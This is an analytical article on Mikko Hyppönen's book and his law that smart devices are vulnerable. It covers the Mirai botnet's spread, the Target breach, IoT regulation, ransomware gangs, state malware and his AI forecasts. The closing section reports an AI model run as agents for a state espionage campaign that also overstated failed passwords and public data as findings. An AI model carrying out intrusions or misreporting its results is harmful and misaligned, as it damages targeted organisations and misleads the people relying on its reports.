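# Mikko Hyppönen's "If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable" and Hyppönen's Law

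## Hyppönen's Law, from a 2016 tweet to a case for legislation

Hyppönen's Law is a rule of thumb in computer security that any appliance described as "smart" is vulnerable. It is named after Mikko Hyppönen, a Finnish malware researcher born in 1969. He joined the antivirus company F-Secure in 1991, later worked for WithSecure, the business-security firm that split off from it in 2022, and left in 2025 for a maker of anti-drone technology. His book for general readers came out in Finnish in October 2021. Sources give both June and August for the English edition, *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* (2022), probably because the e-book and hardcover came out at different times. The online library Bookshare catalogued the e-book on 25 June, and the publisher, Wiley, lists the hardcover under August.

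A smart device is an everyday object that runs software and connects to a network, such as a television, a door lock or a car. Together, these objects make up the Internet of Things (IoT). A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An attacker who finds the same vulnerability in thousands of devices can take them all over and control them together as a botnet.

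### What the law claims

In December 2016 Hyppönen tweeted: "Hypponen's law: Whenever an appliance is described as being 'smart', it's vulnerable." Four months later he wrote a paper around the law with Linus Nyman, an assistant professor at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki. In *The Internet of (Vulnerable) Things*, Hyppönen and Nyman (2017) say the law first appeared in that tweet. But in Carpenter's *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable* (2022), a podcast interview named after the book, Hyppönen thought he had first said it in a talk years earlier, and that people had kept repeating it until it became a law. Both accounts may be true if the talk came before the tweet, but the tweet is the earliest dated version, and the paper was written much closer to the event than the interview.

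The wording has also changed a little. Taken literally, the tweet applies to things labelled "smart". Hyppönen and Nyman instead define a smart thing as one that connects to a network. The short form that became the book's title, "If it's smart, it's vulnerable", was in use by October 2018, when Hyppönen gave the conference talk that F-Secure's *Hypponen's Law* (2018) reports. The company's post extends the law beyond the tweet to anything people can program, connected or not. In the 2022 interview Hyppönen named both code and connectivity as conditions, which is the most useful reading.

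His own illustration there is a pair of watches. Nobody can hack a mechanical wristwatch, because it has no code and no connection. A smartwatch has both, and he told Carpenter that it may be hard to hack but is hackable. The law is therefore about what is possible, not how likely a given watch is to be hacked or how much effort that would take. A smartwatch that no one has ever broken into is no counterexample, and a well-made smart lock and a terrible one both count as "vulnerable". This makes the law nearly impossible to refute and rather uninformative for somebody choosing between two cameras. But a buyer can still learn from it that the connected version of a product brings a kind of risk that the unconnected version did not have.

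The 2017 paper also contains a second, stronger claim that is easily confused with the law. When Hyppönen and other researchers began to examine the first smart devices on the market, they found that the devices "almost invariably" contained significant vulnerabilities. This observation is about the products of a certain period. Better engineering could make it false without refuting the law, and most of the paper is about how to achieve that.

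### Technical problems and people problems

Hyppönen and Nyman start from the security writer Bruce Schneier's remark that appliances are turning into computers that also do something else, so a washing machine becomes a computer that can wash clothes. Its maker has therefore become a software company, often without noticing. They think the underlying cause of many vulnerabilities is that such firms had nothing to do with software a few years earlier and have no experience of security engineering. Some had a commercial reason to hurry, since a connected product sends back data about its use whether or not the buyer benefits from the connection. In 2015, Samsung's co-chief executive promised that all the company's products would be ready for the IoT by 2020, and Hyppönen and Nyman point out that he did not limit this to products where a connection would help the customer.

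They then divide the causes of vulnerability into two kinds. Technical problems are those that an update can fix. Researchers will never stop finding new flaws, so a device is only as safe as its latest update, and many smart devices are difficult or impossible to update. Both the application that runs the kettle and the operating system underneath it have to be replaceable. Some products ship with an operating system so old that its flaws are already public.

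Their other technical example is Telnet, an old method of logging in to a remote machine and typing commands to it. Telnet sends everything unencrypted, including passwords. The computer industry had moved away from it about two decades earlier, but newcomers to software still put it into their cameras and recorders.

Fixing people problems takes education and some interest from the people themselves. The paper's example is the video recorder whose clock blinked 12:00 for years because nobody in the house had learned to set it. That did no harm, but the same indifference towards a default password, which the manufacturer sets at the factory for every unit of a model, leaves a device open to anyone who has read the manual. Professionals make such mistakes too. F-Secure's researchers found control panels on the open internet, with no login, for ski lifts, hospital bed monitoring, steel furnaces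 and the crematoriums of funeral parlours. The paper suggests that some of these panels were first installed on isolated networks, which someone connected to the internet years later without realising what was on them.

People problems and technical problems are not cleanly divided. According to the paper, failing to install an update is a people problem with a technical solution, and the one it proposes, automatic updates, doesn't require users to do anything. The paper's largest case makes the division even less clear.

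### Mirai

On 21 October 2016 a flood of junk traffic overwhelmed Dyn, an American company that translated website names into the numerical addresses computers use. As a result, browsers could not find sites that were running normally. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, listed Twitter, Amazon, Tumblr, Reddit, Spotify and Netflix among those that users had trouble reaching. The traffic came largely from security cameras, video recorders and similar devices controlled by malware called Mirai.

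Mirai's author published its source code that September, so how it found these devices is known in detail. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes the steps. An infected device sent short probes to random internet addresses, on the two ports where Telnet usually listens. If something answered, the device tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. If a camera's factory login was on the list, each visit had about a one in six chance of getting in, and with so many infected devices scanning, there would be more visits. After a successful login, the device reported the address and password to a server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of system, and installed a matching copy of the malware. That copy shut out rival malware, started scanning and waited for orders to attack.

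None of this is sophisticated, but it was fast. On 1 August 2016, 834 devices were scanning within the first minute, and it had infected about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within twenty hours.

The researchers could count infections because Mirai's code gave every probe a sequence number equal to its destination address, while ordinary traffic carries a random 32-bit number. The chance of an accidental match is about one in four billion. Among some 370 billion packets sent to 4.7 million monitored addresses, they would have expected 86 accidental matches but recorded 116.2 billion matches. To avoid counting a device twice when its address changed, they counted only those scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

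Hyppönen and Nyman put the number of appliances in the October attack at "over 100,000". This is lower than those totals because it covers only the attack on Dyn. After the release of the source code, several groups ran competing botnets, and only one of them attacked Dyn. Dyn first reported tens of millions of addresses, according to Fox News' *Cryptography expert digs in to massive internet hack*. It then found that most of these were ordinary computers retrying requests that had gone unanswered, and lowered its estimate to "up to 100,000 malicious endpoints", as quoted in NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of 'complex and sophisticated' cyberattacks*. Antonakakis and colleagues obtained a list of about 107,000 attacking addresses from Dyn and matched 71% of them, roughly 76,000, to Mirai's scanning. The paper's figure is therefore about right for the attack, though two or three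 times too small for the botnet as a whole. Its description of the target as the "backbone" of the internet is less precise. Antonakakis and colleagues think that gaming was probably the real target, because some of the later commands were aimed at Dyn and PlayStation servers together, and separate attacks on Xbox Live and other gaming servers came in between. The attacker may not have meant to disrupt most of Dyn's customers.

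Hyppönen and Nyman write that something as simple as changing the default password would have stopped the attack. For many of the devices this is wrong, at least as advice to owners. Researchers at the security firm Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity that in equipment built on parts from the Chinese manufacturer XiongMai, the Telnet password was hard-coded in the firmware. If an owner changed the password on the settings page, the Telnet login still accepted the old one. A scan on 6 October found more than 515,000 devices with this weakness. In their 2017 paper, the two do advise consumers to avoid products with hard-coded passwords, but shoppers have no obvious way to discover a login that the settings page doesn't show.

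XiongMai said that it had fixed the flaw in September 2015, more than a year before the attack, and that only devices with older software were still exposed. If so, a remedy existed but did not reach the machines that needed it, which is how the paper defines a technical problem. Encryption, which the paper faults Telnet for lacking, would not have stopped Mirai either. Mirai got in by trying passwords, not by eavesdropping, and it also tried them on SSH, Telnet's encrypted successor. The simple change that would have worked was for manufacturers to give each unit a different password or keep remote login off unless the owner turned it on.

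Even that would have worked only for a while. In late November, new variants of Mirai stopped relying on passwords and exploited a programming flaw in home routers, which led to the peak of 600,000 infections and an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The company could send out a fix automatically, and infections fell soon afterwards. Antonakakis and colleagues cite this as an argument for automatic updates, and it is probably the best evidence from the episode for what Hyppönen and Nyman recommend.

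### The Target breach

Most of the cameras in Mirai were useful to the attacker for sending traffic. Hyppönen also warns that attackers can use a device to get into the network behind it. In remarks that F-Secure quotes, he argues that nobody hacks a fridge for the sake of the fridge. His example in the 2018 talk was the theft of card numbers from the American retailer Target, whose attackers, he said, "got in through the ventilation system". The post explains that he meant the computers controlling the ventilation.

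The record does not support this version. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report, traces the entry to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor in Pennsylvania. The attackers stole the login that Fazio had on Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. They used malware sent by email, according to investigators' accounts in KrebsOnSecurity (2014), on which the Senate staff relied. Fazio's president wrote in the firm's *Statement on Target data breach* that it did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. He had an interest in playing down his company's part, but the evidence for the stolen login does not depend on his statement.

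It is still unclear from these accounts how the thieves got from a supplier's login to the cash registers, but the Senate staff thought it likely that Target had not properly isolated the two systems. The thieves then installed malware that copied card data from the registers' memory, and took the details of about 40 million cards. The breach is a good example of attackers entering at a neglected spot to reach something valuable, and it shows that cash registers are computers. It is not evidence that attackers get in through smart devices, though that danger is real in principle, since a hijacked camera is on the same network as the laptops.

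### Why the market does not fix it

Hyppönen thinks manufacturers who apply these well-known fixes lose customers. He told Carpenter that people buying a washing machine ask about the price, not about cybersecurity. Spending money on security makes a product more expensive without making it more attractive to them, so, in his words, "the worst product wins in the marketplace".

Buyers' ignorance is only half of the problem. Even a buyer who understood the risk would have had little selfish reason to pay extra for a secure camera, because the owner of a camera hijacked by Mirai could usually go on using it. The damage fell on Dyn, its customers and people who wanted to watch a film that evening. This counts against remedies that work only by informing buyers. KrebsOnSecurity proposed a seal of approval from an industry association, modelled on the safety marks on electrical goods, which would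 help buyers who care about security. Krebs also wanted the companies that had sold the insecure devices to pay for the clean-up, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

Hyppönen and Nyman want manufacturers to pay as well, through liability. If a new washing machine short-circuits and burns down the house, its maker is liable, and they would extend this liability to digital damage. They see no need for legislators to prescribe how to secure devices, because once insecurity costs money, every manufacturer has to invest in security and careful ones are no longer at a disadvantage. In the abstract, they call legislation "perhaps the only reliable means" of securing connected devices. Elsewhere they are less sure, and in their conclusion they leave policymakers to assess whether it is needed. In Hanken's *Smart products vulnerable according to article about IoT*, Nyman said only that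 new legislation was entirely possible.

By 2022 Hyppönen sounded even more reluctant. He told SC Media that August that regulation fails more often than it succeeds, and gave the example of the European cookie rules, which have taught people to click OK. But he again brought up the washing machine. If it leaks the home's Wi-Fi password and criminals use this to lock every laptop in the house with ransomware, malicious software that holds data until the victim pays, the manufacturer owes nothing, and "maybe that's what we should regulate". He told Carpenter he was "really divided". As a security expert he loved the idea of making software companies liable, but as an employee of one he hated it, because all software companies have bugs in their code.

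That is a frank admission of a conflict of interest, but it also reflects a real difficulty that Hyppönen's Law creates. If every smart device is vulnerable, a rule that makes manufacturers pay for every exploited vulnerability penalizes even the careful ones. The rule might still be sensible, since careful manufacturers would pay less often. The alternative is to make manufacturers pay only when they fall short of some standard, but then somebody has to write the standard, which the 2017 paper was meant to spare legislators from doing.

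### What has become law

Britain began with a short list of requirements in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which received Royal Assent on 6 December 2022 and took effect on 29 April 2024. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) presents Mirai as part of the Act's background. techUK's *PSTI Regulations come into force* (2024) highlights the ban on default passwords. Payne explains in *UK PSTI tightens IoT cyber regulation* that each device must have its own password or have the user create one. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for vulnerability reports and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, according to Lewis Silkin (2023).

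This puts the duty on manufacturers, which is where it belonged, given the hard-coded passwords of 2016. But the Act lets manufacturers set a very short update period as long as they state it, and it binds only those who sell in Britain. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of Mirai's early infections. British rules protect people in Britain from such a botnet only if manufacturers find it easier to build one version for all countries.

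The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires much more. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the text adopted that year, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products with digital elements must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where automatic updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with an option to postpone them. Hyppönen and Nyman recommended the same combination in 2017, after Hyppönen saw drones fall out of the sky because an update began in mid-air.

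The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, added liability for products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the destruction or corruption of private data as damage, alongside injury and damage to property. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability on the ground that a criminal exploited the flaw. Hyppönen's family with the locked laptops would therefore have a plausible claim, but they would have to show that the washing machine was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a vulnerability alone would not prove that. The manufacturer also has a defence if the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This partly answers the worry about unavoidable bugs, though member states may restrict the defence. Only natural persons can claim, so a company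 in Dyn's position, brought down by other people's cameras, could not recover anything from the cameras' manufacturers under the directive.

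## What the book says about devices, crime and states, and how reviewers received it

Hyppönen's Law shares its wording with the book's title but takes up only two pages. The table of contents on Wiley's site lists it on page 130, before two pages on "dumb devices" and two on regulation. Most of the other pieces are about as short, and together they fill roughly 250 pages, in eight chapters on the internet's history, malware, human error, network failures, privacy, cryptocurrencies, espionage and war, and the future. Hyppönen told SC Media that he wanted a guide "your grandma could read and like". He said in Forcepoint's 2022 podcast *Cyber Crime Unicorns, Hypponen's Law and More with Mikko Hypponen* that he had started in 2011 but was taking 140 flights a year, and made no progress until the pandemic left him without an excuse.

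Hyppönen's main thesis is that ours is the first generation to go online. He told Carpenter that a revolution is hard to see while living through it, but that everyone before us lived offline and the internet will now always be part of human life. He expects both the gains and the losses to last. In a short text called *Internet at its best and its worst*, his example of a gain is the only trans person in a small village in the 1990s, who could find support from peers online. The same openness gave conspiracy theorists an audience.

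The book's thesis is so broad that almost any story about computers fits it, as reviewers noticed. In *Book Review*, a blog post from January 2023, Terence Eden found that a book about the security of everyday objects soon became "a series of after-dinner anecdotes". Ben Rothke, in *Ben's Book of the Month*, a column for the RSA security conference, thought that much of it was about smart devices. The division of pages supports Eden's view, since the chapter that contains the law has sixteen pages, some of them on power grids and factories, while cryptocurrencies get twenty.

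Reviewers also liked those twenty pages least. Eden compared the essays on Bitcoin and digital collectibles to padded-out Wikipedia entries. Juha Saarinen, in the New Zealand Herald, wanted more in them about speculation and crime, and wished an editor had brought together topics that come up several chapters apart. Eden also wanted citations. Hyppönen writes that petrol cars could hardly have competed if electric ones had become popular first, and Eden objects that electric cars did become popular first. Still, both liked the book. Eden called it "Decent", and Saarinen found "some real gold" in it.

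Other reviewers were more generous. Security Boulevard highly recommended the book in September 2022, mainly for its history and stories, though much of that review is the publisher's description. getAbstract, a company that sells book summaries, gave it an editorial rating of 8 and tagged it as suitable for beginners. Wiley's page lists fifteen endorsements, one of which repeats the end of Rothke's review word for word. None is critical, but that means little because publishers print endorsements to sell books. There seems to be no scholarly review.

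### Connected "dumb" devices

Hyppönen told SC Media that he worries even more about dumb devices than smart ones, meaning appliances that go online for their maker's benefit without the user knowing. In the getAbstract interview *Security Is a Process, and That Includes the Culture in a Company*, he gives the book's example of a kitchen mixer. Nobody needs an app for a mixer, but its manufacturer would like to know how many are in use in Paraguay, or whether to advertise more on the east side of Tokyo. He expects that information to be worth more than the connection once a connection costs a cent. In 2022 he said this was not happening yet.

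A careful owner can put a smart television on a separate Wi-Fi network, so that anyone who hijacks it cannot reach the laptops. This won't work for the mixer, because it will connect through the mobile network instead of the owner's router. But an attacker also couldn't use the mixer to reach laptops on the home network, so Hyppönen's story of the hacked washing machine would not apply. The mixer could still send out data about its owner and be used in a botnet, and the owner could do little about either.

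Hyppönen's Law doesn't help the buyer here, since nobody will describe the mixer as smart. Hyppönen therefore looks to legislation, despite his doubts about regulation in general. He suggests requiring manufacturers to tell buyers clearly that a product is online and let them opt out. His forecast assumes that the data will be worth more than the whole cost of the connection, including the chip and years of mobile service.

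Owners already fail to notice what their smart devices are doing. Hyppönen described a heat pump that keeps warming a summer cottage while a Russian gang uses it to flood internet servers with traffic. The owner may find out only when the internet provider calls or disconnects the house. According to ZDNet's *Cybersecurity in the future*, Hyppönen calls cheap devices that nobody can update "IoT asbestos". People once thought asbestos was an excellent building material too, and then had to live with what they had installed.

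### Crime as a business

In the early 1990s, Hyppönen was fighting viruses that teenage boys wrote for fun and that spread when people carried floppy disks between computers. He dates the change to 2003, when organised gangs began to make money from malware. ZDNet reported that by June 2022 such gangs were behind more than 98% of the malware samples WithSecure scanned each day.

Hyppönen calls the richest cybercrime gangs "cybercrime unicorns", after the investors' term for a start-up worth over a billion dollars. He came up with the name around 2017, more or less as a joke, and no audits confirm what the gangs are worth. His examples include REvil, Conti and LockBit. In his account, these gangs pay monthly salaries, run data centres, and employ lawyers as well as analysts who work out how much ransom to demand. They grew rich partly by keeping their takings in Bitcoin while its price soared.

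Hyppönen thinks the biggest failure is that the police catch so few cybercriminals. He was briefly hopeful after the US State Department offered $10 million for information on ransomware gangs. A member who read about the reward would realise that his friends had too, and that he had better talk first. Hyppönen told Forcepoint that from October 2021 there were more arrests than ever before in countries that had rarely made them, including Russia. The Russian police lost interest after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

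Most of the unicorns' money comes from ransomware. Criminals had long sold stolen information to the highest bidder, and Hyppönen says the real innovation was realizing that the highest bidder is often the owner. At first the gangs only encrypted a victim's files and sold the key. Bitcoin gave them a convenient way to collect payment. The Belfer Center's *The First Decade of Corporate Ransomware* dates the first such attacks on companies to 2014. A company with good, recent backups could restore its files and ignore the demand.

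The gangs responded by copying the files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies, which backups can't prevent. Hyppönen has advised companies not to pay and watched them pay anyway. He told Carpenter that executives could usually live with the loss of business plans and patent applications. The email archive typically changes their minds, because it contains employees' messages to the company's health service about their illnesses. He knows of at least two law enforcement agencies that paid.

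A victim who pays a ransom has to trust the gang, and Hyppönen thinks this is often reasonable. Nobody would pay a gang again if it published the files after collecting the money, so some gangs even run support desks to help victims recover their data. This argument is stronger for encryption than for leaks, because a victim can check within hours that a key works but can never confirm that a thief has deleted every copy.

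The people whose records are held to ransom don't decide whether to pay. The book includes a long case study of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy centre that failed to protect its patients' confidential notes. Baillie Gifford's *Mikko Hyppönen* (2023) mentions his efforts to help the patients and quotes the book's comparison of data to uranium, which is "highly valuable and dangerous" and may stay so forever.

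### How advertising replaced the two-cent weather forecast

Leaks can expose only data that someone has collected, and Hyppönen tells a story in the book about how companies came to collect so much of it. In 1994, when he was setting up his company's first website, his colleagues wondered how anyone would pay for news or weather reports on the web. They assumed that browsers would have a payment button, which a reader would click to pay perhaps two cents for tomorrow's forecast.

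The button never came, and Google, Facebook and others gave their services away, built profiles of their users, and earned their money from advertisers. Hyppönen says that they sell this information to the highest bidder, which is a little imprecise. Advertisers mostly buy the chance to reach people who fit a profile, and the company keeps the profile itself. His worry about elections still holds, because a campaign can use the same service to show each voter a different message.

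Hyppönen writes in his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club that "Privacy is dead, and we killed it." The "we" seems harsh, since he told Carpenter that new users must either accept thirty pages of legal terms or go without the service. He tried going without and found that he couldn't. "Dead" may also be too strong. He told Carpenter that nothing would reverse the loss, but he told getAbstract that laws could still stop the mixer from sending out data about its owner. Legal protection is more plausible for data that nobody has collected yet than for profiles that already exist.

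### Police malware and Stuxnet

Governments want people's data too. *The first time we encountered law enforcement malware* (Hyppönen, 2022), an extract from the book that the German site netzpolitik.org published with Wiley's permission, describes how police powers grew along with technology. The police gained the right to tap landlines, then mobile calls, then text messages and email. When encryption made intercepted traffic unreadable, they gained the right to put malware on suspects' devices, where it reads messages before encryption or after decryption. To install it, officers may break into a home with a warrant, or have an internet provider tamper with something the suspect downloads.

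His example is R2D2, a program that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, found in 2011. The club was helping someone accused of customs violations, who suspected that border guards at Munich airport had infected a laptop. The program logged what the user typed in Firefox, Skype and two chat programs. Hyppönen wrote in a blog post at the time, *Possible Governmental Backdoor Found ("Case R2D2")*, that it could also take screenshots and record Skype calls. The club feared that antivirus companies would choose not to detect government software. It contacted Hyppönen before going public because he had said in a speech that he would protect users from malware whatever its source. F-Secure released its detection with the blog post. Avast followed three hours later and McAfee an hour after that.

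In the extract, Hyppönen justifies this by defining malware as software that the user does not want on the computer, which he calls a technical definition, "not political or societal". But putting the user's wishes above a court's warrant is a political choice. The definition would also cover any software the mixer runs to report on its owner. The antivirus company Sophos gave a better reason in Graham Cluley's *German 'Government' R2D2 Trojan FAQ*, which is that nothing stops a criminal from taking over a police program and using it on innocent people. Even someone who trusts the police completely can accept that argument, and it is close to Hyppönen's own law.

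The extract is less reliable on who was responsible. Hyppönen writes that Germany's federal government created R2D2, although in 2011, as The Conversation reported, he wrote that he could not confirm this. Virus Bulletin's *Government trojan found on German computers* (2011) reports that four German states admitted using the spyware, while federal law enforcement agencies at first denied involvement. How the spyware was used matters more than who created it, because a 2008 constitutional court ruling had restricted secret online searches to grave cases, such as threats to human life, and a customs case seems far less serious.

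Governments use malware abroad for sabotage as well as spying. Hyppönen says that cyberweapons appeal to armed forces because they are effective, cheaper than the alternatives, and deniable. His main example is Stuxnet, a worm that took over the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and damaged the centrifuges. According to most accounts, it arrived on USB sticks, since the plant's control network was not on the internet. If so, Stuxnet supports the broader version of Hyppönen's Law, which also applies to devices that are not connected to the internet.

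Stuxnet broke machines, but it is less clear whether it achieved much. Iran confirmed in November 2010 that a worm had affected its centrifuges, according to Digital News Asia's *Mikko's world*. The journalist Kim Zetter's history of Stuxnet, which the Council on Foreign Relations reviewed, includes the views of people who think the worm had little effect on Iran's nuclear capabilities. Zetter calls Stuxnet a remarkable achievement but also "remarkably reckless", because the United States made such attacks legitimate while being the country most exposed to them.

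Hyppönen later qualified the claim about cost. He told Baillie Gifford that a cyberweapon may last only 12 to 36 months before a software update closes the vulnerability it depends on. A government can't parade it like a missile, so it deters nobody. If the government never uses it, it loses the whole investment. A cyberweapon may well be cheaper than an air raid, but a government that wants to keep one ready has to keep paying for new ones.

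The claim that cyberweapons are deniable has held up better. In June 2012 American newspapers reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Ten years later Hyppönen told Forcepoint that everyone knew who wrote it, "yet I still can't prove it". Fast16, a newer discovery, is perhaps a better example. Schneier on Security's *April 2026 Archives* (2026) describes it as malware that somebody, probably the United States, deployed against Iran years before Stuxnet. It silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and simulations, so its victims could have blamed their own research or equipment. Hyppönen calls 2010 a key year for state sabotage, but it now looks more like the year the public learned that such sabotage was happening.

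A cyberattack can also spread beyond its target. NotPetya, which Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, looked like ransomware but overwrote data, so paying a ransom could not bring it back. It arrived through updates to an accounting program used by companies with Ukrainian offices, including the shipping company Maersk. Hyppönen told getAbstract that Maersk kept its user accounts and access rights on 151 servers around the world, each of which seemed to be a backup for the others. NotPetya hit them all at once. Maersk still had backups of its data, but no record of who was allowed to log in. Hyppönen doubts that the Russians understood how far the attack would spread.

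He also expected more cyberattacks than he saw after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In June of that year he told Forcepoint that Russia had tried, and that Ukraine had become very good at defence after eight years of practice. In September he told Carpenter that Russian generals probably think such attacks matter more in peacetime. Both explanations may be partly right, but other countries can learn from Ukraine's defences and not from a Russian decision to hold back.

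### Have devices ever been more secure?

Hyppönen's summary for the Next Big Idea Club lists five insights from the book. The third is that smart devices are vulnerable, and the fifth is that our devices have never been more secure. He says the fifth sounds wrong because security work is like the video game Tetris, where completed lines vanish and mistakes pile up. If a company's staff work through the night to patch their servers and prevent an attack, newspapers don't report it.

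"Security Tetris" explains why people would miss an improvement in security, but it isn't evidence of one, since successes would be just as invisible if security were getting worse. Hyppönen's evidence comes from phones and computers. Home users often caught ransomware when their computers still ran Flash and Java, two add-ons that attackers often exploited, but he says this has become much rarer. Phones are his best example, because they have come to resemble game consoles. A PlayStation owner can run only programs that Sony has approved. An iPhone works in much the same way, so an attacker who tricks someone into downloading a malicious file still can't easily get it to run.

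More secure devices don't necessarily make people safer. Saarinen says the old viruses have been replaced by ransomware gangs, state hacking and companies that live off personal data, which he calls "much worse". Rothke agrees that the war on viruses is more or less won but that the threats have grown. Neither contradicts Hyppönen, whose claim was about devices. If a household's devices are each half as likely to be hijacked, but it owns three times as many, it should expect 50% more hijackings. The new devices are also the less secure ones. Hyppönen told getAbstract that attackers now target heat pumps and doorbells because they are so much easier to attack than computers. His claim is therefore convincing for phones and laptops, but doubtful for the products the book is named after.

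The law is only about what is possible, so phones do not contradict it. Phones also differ in how closed they are. Hyppönen told SC Media in 2022 that Android and Apple's mobile systems were the biggest security improvement of the previous fifteen years, but he later named Android phones among the devices on which consumers most often catch malware. Even consoles can be hacked. The April 2026 newsletter of Schneier (2026) has an item on the hacking of Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, and another on a robot vacuum cleaner.

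Closed systems also do little against attacks on people. Hyppönen says that most of the trouble ordinary users now run into is fraud and account theft, and a stolen password works even if its owner typed it on an iPhone. Companies are also exposed to attacks through people. In a story from the book, reprinted by Security Boulevard, Hyppönen remarked over lunch at Google that the company's security was so good that a foreign intelligence service would do better to get its spies hired there. Someone across the table replied that such spies probably already worked there.

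Users of a closed system give up some control. Someone who buys an iPad owns a computer but can't run whatever they like on it, and a company that decides which programs may run can also shut out competitors and take a share of every sale. Hyppönen admitted this to SC Media but still opposed the European Union's plans to open up Apple's App Store. "We don't like monopolies. We don't like malware, but we have to choose one", he said. The choice is probably less stark. The EU has since made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones there, and Apple still screens their apps for malware.

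Hyppönen would go further in taking decisions away from users. In a passage Eden quotes, he asks how much security knowledge anyone can expect from "pre-teens or pensioners", and suggests shifting responsibility to the makers of operating systems, software companies, telecom operators and security companies. Eden points out that Hyppönen's employer would profit from this, but finds it hard to disagree with him.

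## The book's forecasts about AI, compared with events since

The book's table of contents lists four short pieces on artificial intelligence in the last chapter, on pages 234 to 239, before Hyppönen turns to the metaverse.

Hyppönen opens the chapter, which O'Reilly's *The Future* previews, with an article he read in a Finnish technology magazine in 1984. The magazine predicted that computers would surpass people on every scale, and that artificial intelligence would have arrived once a computer beat the world's best chess player. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, but by then people saw it as just a very powerful calculator. Hyppönen thinks people repeatedly set a goal they believe only an intelligent machine could reach, then decide it didn't take intelligence once a machine reaches it.

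Hyppönen has a point, but people had a good reason to change their minds about chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the magazine was wrong to treat a win as a sign that computers were ahead in general. Deep Blue searched a limited number of moves ahead and estimated which positions were good. It did not anticipate "all possible outcomes", as Hyppönen claims it did, because chess has far too many.

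Large language models, AI systems trained on text that produce and act on language, are harder to dismiss in this way because one model can do so many different things. In the 2023 Forcepoint podcast *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*, Hyppönen said the models probably speak better Finnish than he does, though nobody set out to teach them the language. He was less alarmed about job losses than the title of one of the book's pieces, "AI Will Take Our Jobs", suggests. He expected people to lose their jobs to colleagues who were better at using AI, and thought companies were too quick to try replacing staff with machines.

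### Why criminals were slow to use AI

"Smart Malware" takes up one page of the book, but Hyppönen had been making forecasts about criminals and AI in interviews for years. In 2018 he thought AI-enabled attacks were unlikely any time soon. A year later, in Computer Weekly's *AI-enabled cyber attacks a reality soon, warns Mikko Hypponen*, he said he still knew of no criminal group using AI, although some security companies claimed otherwise in their marketing.

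He gave SC Media two reasons in August 2022: the gangs were doing fine with their existing methods, and people who understood machine learning were scarce and could earn a good living legally. He still found it strange that people were running every botnet by hand when a simple script could have done much of the work.

He expected this to change because the tools were getting easier to use, so criminals would no longer have to recruit someone with a computer science degree. This explanation is plausible for gangs, but it doesn't apply to states, since an intelligence agency can offer an AI specialist a legal job.

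### Forecasts from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 Hyppönen told Computer Weekly that the first AI-enabled attacks could come "within the next year". He expected them to be rudimentary, but soon followed by malware that rewrote itself to get past obstacles. In 2022 he told SC Media that criminal gangs hadn't started using AI yet, so by his own account the forecast failed. He now expected them to start within "a year or two".

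In 2023 Hyppönen told Forcepoint that real attackers were using malware that rewrote its own code with a language model. He had not yet seen a fully automated malware campaign, but he thought one was already possible and would happen soon. The claim about real attackers was probably too strong. In TNW's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen's 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (January 2024), he said that his team had found three worms that used a language model to rewrite themselves each time they spread. All three were on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had turned up in a real network.

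These worms were one of his five threats for 2024. The others were deepfakes, "deep scams", AI that finds unknown software flaws, and fully automated malware campaigns, which he ranked first. He used "deep scams" to mean ordinary frauds on a huge scale. A romance scammer who can manage three or four victims at once could use a language model to deceive 10,000, in languages the scammer doesn't speak. Hyppönen had seen only three financial scams with convincing deepfakes, but he expected many more and advised families and colleagues to agree on a safe word.

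Fraud has moved in the direction he predicted. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that advertising fraud campaigns used to involve tens of apps and now involve hundreds (Zorz, 2026, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*). That increase is large, but far smaller than the jump from four victims to 10,000. Attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier (Markovic, 2026, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*). AI probably explains part of that rise, but the figures can't show how much.

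### How much of an attack AI has run

A Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the first well-documented attack that AI mostly carried out. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group ran Claude as a team of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out tasks.

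Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The overall estimate is uncertain because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests and can't see what attackers do outside Claude. Claude also slowed the attackers by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so somebody had to check its results.

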